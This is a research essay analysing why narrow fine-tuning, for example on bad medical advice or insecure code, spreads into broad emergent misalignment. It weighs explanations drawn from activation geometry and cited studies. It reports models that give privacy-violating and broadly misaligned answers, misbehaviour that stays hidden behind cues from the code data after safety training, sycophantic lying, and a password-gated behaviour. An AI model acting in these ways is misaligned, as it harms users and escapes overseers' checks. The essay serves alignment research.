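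The medical-advice experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation, since a model trained on five good answers for every bad one still became broadly misaligned. The good answers may not have differed from the bad ones in a way that taught the model where to limit the behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on advice that is right in its own setting, such as keeping research data so that others can check the results. The models then recommended keeping or sharing data where this would violate users' privacy. Misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4 percent to between 11.9 and 31.2 percent. The models had learned the behaviour but not when it is appropriate, as the cost argument predicts.

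Adding 50 correct answers about privacy to the 1,000 training examples returned misalignment to its original level, but adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it. Good advice about finance might similarly do little to contradict misaligned answers to open-ended questions about wishes or dinner guests.

Bakman and colleagues also found that separating the contexts worsened the fit. During fine-tuning, they subtracted a multiple of the average activation for the test questions from the activations for the training questions. Misalignment fell in most settings, but the average training loss ended at 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning. The narrow medical solution also fit worse. Both results are limited evidence for the gate, because almost any interference with training would raise the loss.

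Even the "general" solution depends partly on context. Li and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on insecure code, models gave less severely misaligned answers to prompts that were further from the training prompts. Across four models and a random sample of user prompts, the rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.75. It averaged only −0.08 when models were instead told to be evil in a system prompt, though individual models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. If fine-tuning had produced a rule that ignored context, the fine-tuned models should also have shown no consistent relation between distance and misalignment.

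The relevant context may be the type of task rather than the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads widely across subjects but depends more on whether the task is similar to the one in training. For example, when acting as tutors on any subject, models trained on misaligned tutoring misbehaved more than models trained on misaligned critiques. A model may therefore learn a condition on the task without learning one on the subject. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice may well teach a model to give bad advice, but not to limit it to medicine, because nothing in the data requires that limit.

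### Averaging over narrow directions

A general direction might also be stable because it is an average of narrow ones. If fine-tuning moves the narrow directions, such as those for bad medical and legal advice, in unrelated ways, the movements partly cancel in the average. The following derivation doesn't come from any of the cited studies.

Take $n$ narrow directions of equal length $|v|$, and write each as $v_i = g + s_i$. The shared component $g$ is their mean, and the specific parts $s_i$ add up to zero. Suppose fine-tuning adds a shift of length $\sigma$ to each, perpendicular to the directions and unrelated to the other shifts. The average of these shifts has a length of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which gives

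$$\tan\theta_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{\sigma}{|v|},\qquad \tan\theta_{\text{mean}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n\,|g|}$$

The shift in the mean is smaller, but the mean is also shorter because the specific parts have cancelled. It turns less than the narrow directions only if $|g|/|v|$ exceeds $1/\sqrt n$. If $c$ is the average cosine between pairs of narrow directions, the same result can be written as

$$\tan\theta_{\text{mean}}=\frac{\tan\theta_{\text{narrow}}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}$$

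Averaging therefore protects a general direction only if the narrow directions already resemble one another. With 25 narrow directions of length 1 and shifts of length 0.75, the results are:

| Length of shared component | Shifts | Narrow directions turn by | Mean turns by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Independent | 37° | 14° |
| 0.2 | Independent | 37° | 37° |
| 0.6 | Common part 0.45, independent part 0.6 | 37° | 38° |

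In the last row, every narrow direction still shifts by 0.75 in total, since 0.45² + 0.6² = 0.75². The common part does not cancel, and it is large enough to remove the whole advantage of averaging.

Measured cosines suggest that the protection is often modest. The three Olmo directions from Li and colleagues had an average pairwise cosine of 0.30. By the formula, their mean would turn 31 degrees when each direction turns 37. The directions that Bakman and colleagues extracted for gender equality, privacy and physical safety were nearly at right angles, so their mean would turn about as far as each of them.

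Fine-tuning also tends to shift narrow directions in related ways. A rank-1 adapter can write along only one vector $b$, so at its own layer it shifts every narrow direction along the same line. These shifts cancel in the mean only if they differ in sign. Larger adapters allow more varied shifts, but training on data with one consistent message is still unlikely to move similar concepts in opposite ways.

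Truthfulness is the best-studied example of coexisting broad and narrow directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for one kind worked on the others but did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. A direction that looks narrow may therefore mix general and specific parts, as the derivation assumes.

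But the researchers found five mutually perpendicular general directions, rather than a single average, and each separated true from false across subjects. After they removed the first four from the activations, further directions still worked for one kind of truth but did little better than guessing on the rest. Steering along specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered its performance. In the medical-advice experiment, the general vector was more effective, so general directions are more efficient in some cases but not all.

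A general direction that averages several narrow ones can also appear stable after becoming a much worse guide to one of them. If six narrow directions have an average cosine of one third, and one turns by 45 degrees while the others stay fixed, their mean turns by only 14 degrees. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moved sycophantic lying away from the other kinds of lying. Probes trained on four of the five truth types detected it with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

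Averaging can't explain the result of the noise test on medical advice. The test added noise to a single trained vector or adapter, so there were no separate shifts to cancel out.

### Support from pretraining

A concept that occurs in much of the text is useful for many predictions, so pretraining may connect its direction to many later computations. Pushing an activation along that direction would then change the output a lot.

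Suppose fine-tuning can push along two directions, and later layers multiply a push along the general one by 3 and a push along the narrow one by 1. If fitting the data requires a total change of 1, gradient descent from zero ends with the smallest combined push that produces it, which is 0.3 along the general direction and 0.1 along the narrow one. The general direction then produces 0.9 of the change. A purely narrow solution would need a push three times as long as a purely general one. Like the averaging argument, this is a derivation, not a published result, but it is consistent with the medical-advice experiment, where the general vectors were shorter.

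Pretraining may also explain why different kinds of misbehaviour share a direction. One commenter on the medical-advice report suggested that characters in text tend to be bad in many ways or in none, so the concept of a "stereotypical bad guy" helps a model predict text. A doctor who gives dangerous advice but is otherwise kind is a rarer character.

There is evidence that fine-tuning builds on what the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues could predict alignment after narrow fine-tuning from the pretrained model's activations as well as from those of the instruction-tuned model they started with. The early persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed and the persona directions in Nadaf's study also fit this explanation. According to the theory by Anguita and colleagues, however, pretraining on too little data produces features too weak to reuse, and the relative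 size of the layers' initial weights then makes little difference to fine-tuning.

The explanation so far covers which direction fine-tuning uses, but even a well-supported direction can still change afterwards. If later data train the opposite behaviour, a direction with a multiplier of 3 loses its effect nine times as fast as one with a multiplier of 1, because the multiplier increases both the gradient and the effect of each step. Support preserves a direction only if the new data include texts whose predictions depend on it and that use the concept in the same way as before. If 10 percent of 10,000 fine-tuning examples use a broad concept in this way and 0.1 percent use a narrow one, 1,000 examples can correct an accidental shift in the broad concept's direction, but only 10 can correct a shift in the narrow one's.

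*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) studies elasticity, the tendency of models to return to their pretraining distribution. It compares successive versions of a model, each with its own dataset. For all the models and datasets tested, training a later version on the earlier version's data reached a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later data. Models also returned quickly to their pretraining distribution when fine-tuned against the aim of post-training, for instance on unsafe examples after safe ones. These results could reflect stronger preservation of earlier training, but the loss comparison uses different data in each direction, so the earlier data may have been easier to fit.

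*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a proposed explanation in which pretraining exerts a stronger pull than alignment because it uses far more data. It also cites the finding that models trained on more aligned examples did better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on harmful ones. The amount of data can't exert a pull directly, because the pretraining data are normally absent from fine-tuning. Any pull has to come from how pretraining arranged the weights, and these experiments measured behaviour without tracking any directions. They also don't support the idea that breadth brings stability, since safe behaviour applies to requests on any subject, yet it is what deteriorates, because post-training added it late.

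Some cases fit badly even if stability depends on how early a direction forms rather than how broad it is. The early evil vectors from Apertus failed on the finished assistant, and the prompt-length direction rotated more than the one for harmful requests. Work by Merullo and colleagues on narrow facts suggests that support depends on how often text uses a concept, whether the concept is broad or narrow.

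### Absence of training pressure

A direction may persist simply because the new data put no training pressure on it. Training pressure here means how strongly the examples push a behaviour or direction to change. In the usual loss for language models, an example raises the score of its correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token, so the pressure depends on both the data and the model.

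*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* illustrates how little data may be needed to undo an edit. Besides the edit that shortened replies, the paper describes one that reduced the rate of a safety-related behaviour from 90 to 6 percent on average. About 260 of the fine-tuning examples, or 0.1 percent, showed the suppressed behaviour. If we treat the rates as token probabilities, each of these examples pushes the edited model toward the behaviour about nine times as strongly as it pushes the original model (0.94 versus 0.10).

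After supervised fine-tuning, 31 percent of that edit's effect remained, compared with an average of 73 percent for brevity, which the data seldom contradicted. After reinforcement learning, where the opposing signal was sparser, both edits kept nearly all their effect. The researchers conclude that a behaviour fades when training works against it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not vary the number of opposing examples and the two behaviours differ in other ways. SOLAR fits it poorly, since its replies returned to full length although few examples directly opposed brevity.

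A result from Dubiński and colleagues fits this explanation and contradicts the idea that general solutions are always more stable. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models broadly misaligned. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Models that passed the standard tests afterwards could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code data. The chat training had removed the general misbehaviour but left a conditional version. The chat examples trained the models' behaviour in ordinary conversation and did very little to train their responses to requests that look like the code data.

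*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that aligned examples from other subjects and tasks can reverse misalignment caused by narrow training. The two findings may be compatible, because that study averaged misalignment over a broad set of prompts, which would make behaviour that depends on particular cues easy to miss.

If directions moved only when the data concerned them, distillation on reasoning should have left most of them alone. In Tsatsos's study, directions built from arbitrary groupings of prompts rotated by about 30 degrees or more. The reason is probably that all texts pass through the same weights. If training on an input $a$ adds $b\,a^\top$ to a weight matrix, the output for any other input $x$ changes by

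$$b\,(a\cdot x)$$

A direction $d$, defined as the difference between two groups of inputs, changes by $b\,(a\cdot d)$, so it stays the same only if it is at right angles to the training inputs. Bakman and colleagues used a similar argument to explain how a behaviour learned for research data could spread to users' private data. Before fine-tuning, the activations for the two kinds of question were already similar, and training shifted both in similar ways. The shifts for questions from unrelated datasets were much less similar to those for the training questions.

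A direction can therefore change even without direct pressure on it. To stay stable, it must also overlap little with the fine-tuning data, which is less likely for a direction that varies across text on every subject. For persona directions, however, the changes in effect during post-training match the direct pressure quite well.

### Measurement as a rival explanation

General directions may also seem more stable because researchers estimate them from more varied data. Sampling noise accounts for part of this effect, but the variety of the data would matter even with unlimited examples.

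Suppose every subject adds an accidental component of length 1, such as its typical tone or vocabulary, to a concept that also has length 1. A direction estimated from one subject contains the whole of that component. In a direction estimated from 25 subjects, the unrelated components average out to a length of 0.2. Now suppose fine-tuning leaves the concept alone but turns each accidental component to a right angle. The cosines between the old and new directions are

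$$\frac{1}{1+1}=0.50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+0.04}=0.96$$

The narrow direction seems to have turned by 60 degrees and the broad one by 16, although the concept has not moved in either case. Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning doesn't prevent this apparent rotation, because the accidental component has changed.

Narrow training data can produce a worse probe even before any fine-tuning. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares truth probes in Llama-3.1-8B on a collection of exam questions. Probes trained on 70 percent of the questions generally did worse on the remaining 30 percent than probes trained on simple factual statements. Simple statements may isolate truth better than exam answers do, even for judging exam answers. If a probe trained on exam questions later failed on a fine-tuned model, the cause could be the probe's training rather than the fine-tuning.

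Prompt wording has a similar effect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to assess truth changes the directions that probes find and how well they transfer. Without an instruction, probes from one arithmetic task reached an average AUC of 0.96 on factual questions at one layer, while those from another arithmetic task transferred poorly. With instructions, arithmetic probes transferred to factual questions noticeably better. Researchers who compare a base model with an assistant using a different prompt format for each may therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for drift.

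Studies in this area often use small samples. Haseeb and Tahir computed each misalignment direction from only 50 pairs of responses, so differences in content or style could have contributed to the result.

Measurement error is a serious alternative explanation wherever researchers had to estimate the directions they compared. It could account for part of the difference between Duan's probes for personal data and for unsafe requests, and for part of the gap between broad and narrow dictionary features in Pythia. It can't explain the medical-advice comparisons, which involved no estimated directions. It also can't explain why models trained on bad medical advice misbehave on other subjects, because that misbehavior is visible in their answers.

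### Which explanations compete

The averaging and measurement explanations compete most directly, because both predict that a direction built from many subjects will turn less than one built from a single subject. Researchers can test them by estimating the narrow direction from more numerous and varied examples. Much of the apparent drift should disappear if measurement is responsible, but it will remain if averaging is responsible, because in that case the narrow directions really do move. Both can contribute, but any part of the gap in stability that one explains is not evidence for the other.

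A narrow solution may be less stable because it needs a condition, and a general one may be more stable because pretraining supports it. Both explanations can hold. A gate adds to the loss of the narrow solution, and pretraining support makes the general one effective with a smaller change. That support could also provide the push towards broad misbehaviour after the penalty is removed, which the simple gate did not provide. A commenter on the medical-advice report said that, in their experience, teaching a model to give good answers only when it receives a password takes more data and training than changing its personality. This fits both explanations, because a password rule is conditional and is also unlike most text. A behaviour with no history in pretraining would help distinguish between the explanations. If a meaningless habit, such as ending every answer with an invented word, also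 spread beyond the subject of its training data, the extra loss from a condition would be enough to explain it.

Averaging stabilizes a general direction only if the shifts in the narrow directions are unrelated to each other, but training pressure from data that consistently oppose a concept should shift them in the same way. Averaging could therefore protect a general direction from incidental changes during unrelated training, but it would offer much less protection from data about the concept itself.

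The support and pressure explanations can both hold if support determines which solution fine-tuning reaches and pressure determines whether that solution lasts. But they make opposite predictions when new data act strongly against a concept that pretraining supports well. If support made the direction for a well-supported concept hard to move, fine-tuning on bad medical advice should have left the truth direction in Llama 3.3 70B nearly unchanged. It turned by about 55 degrees, which favours the pressure explanation.
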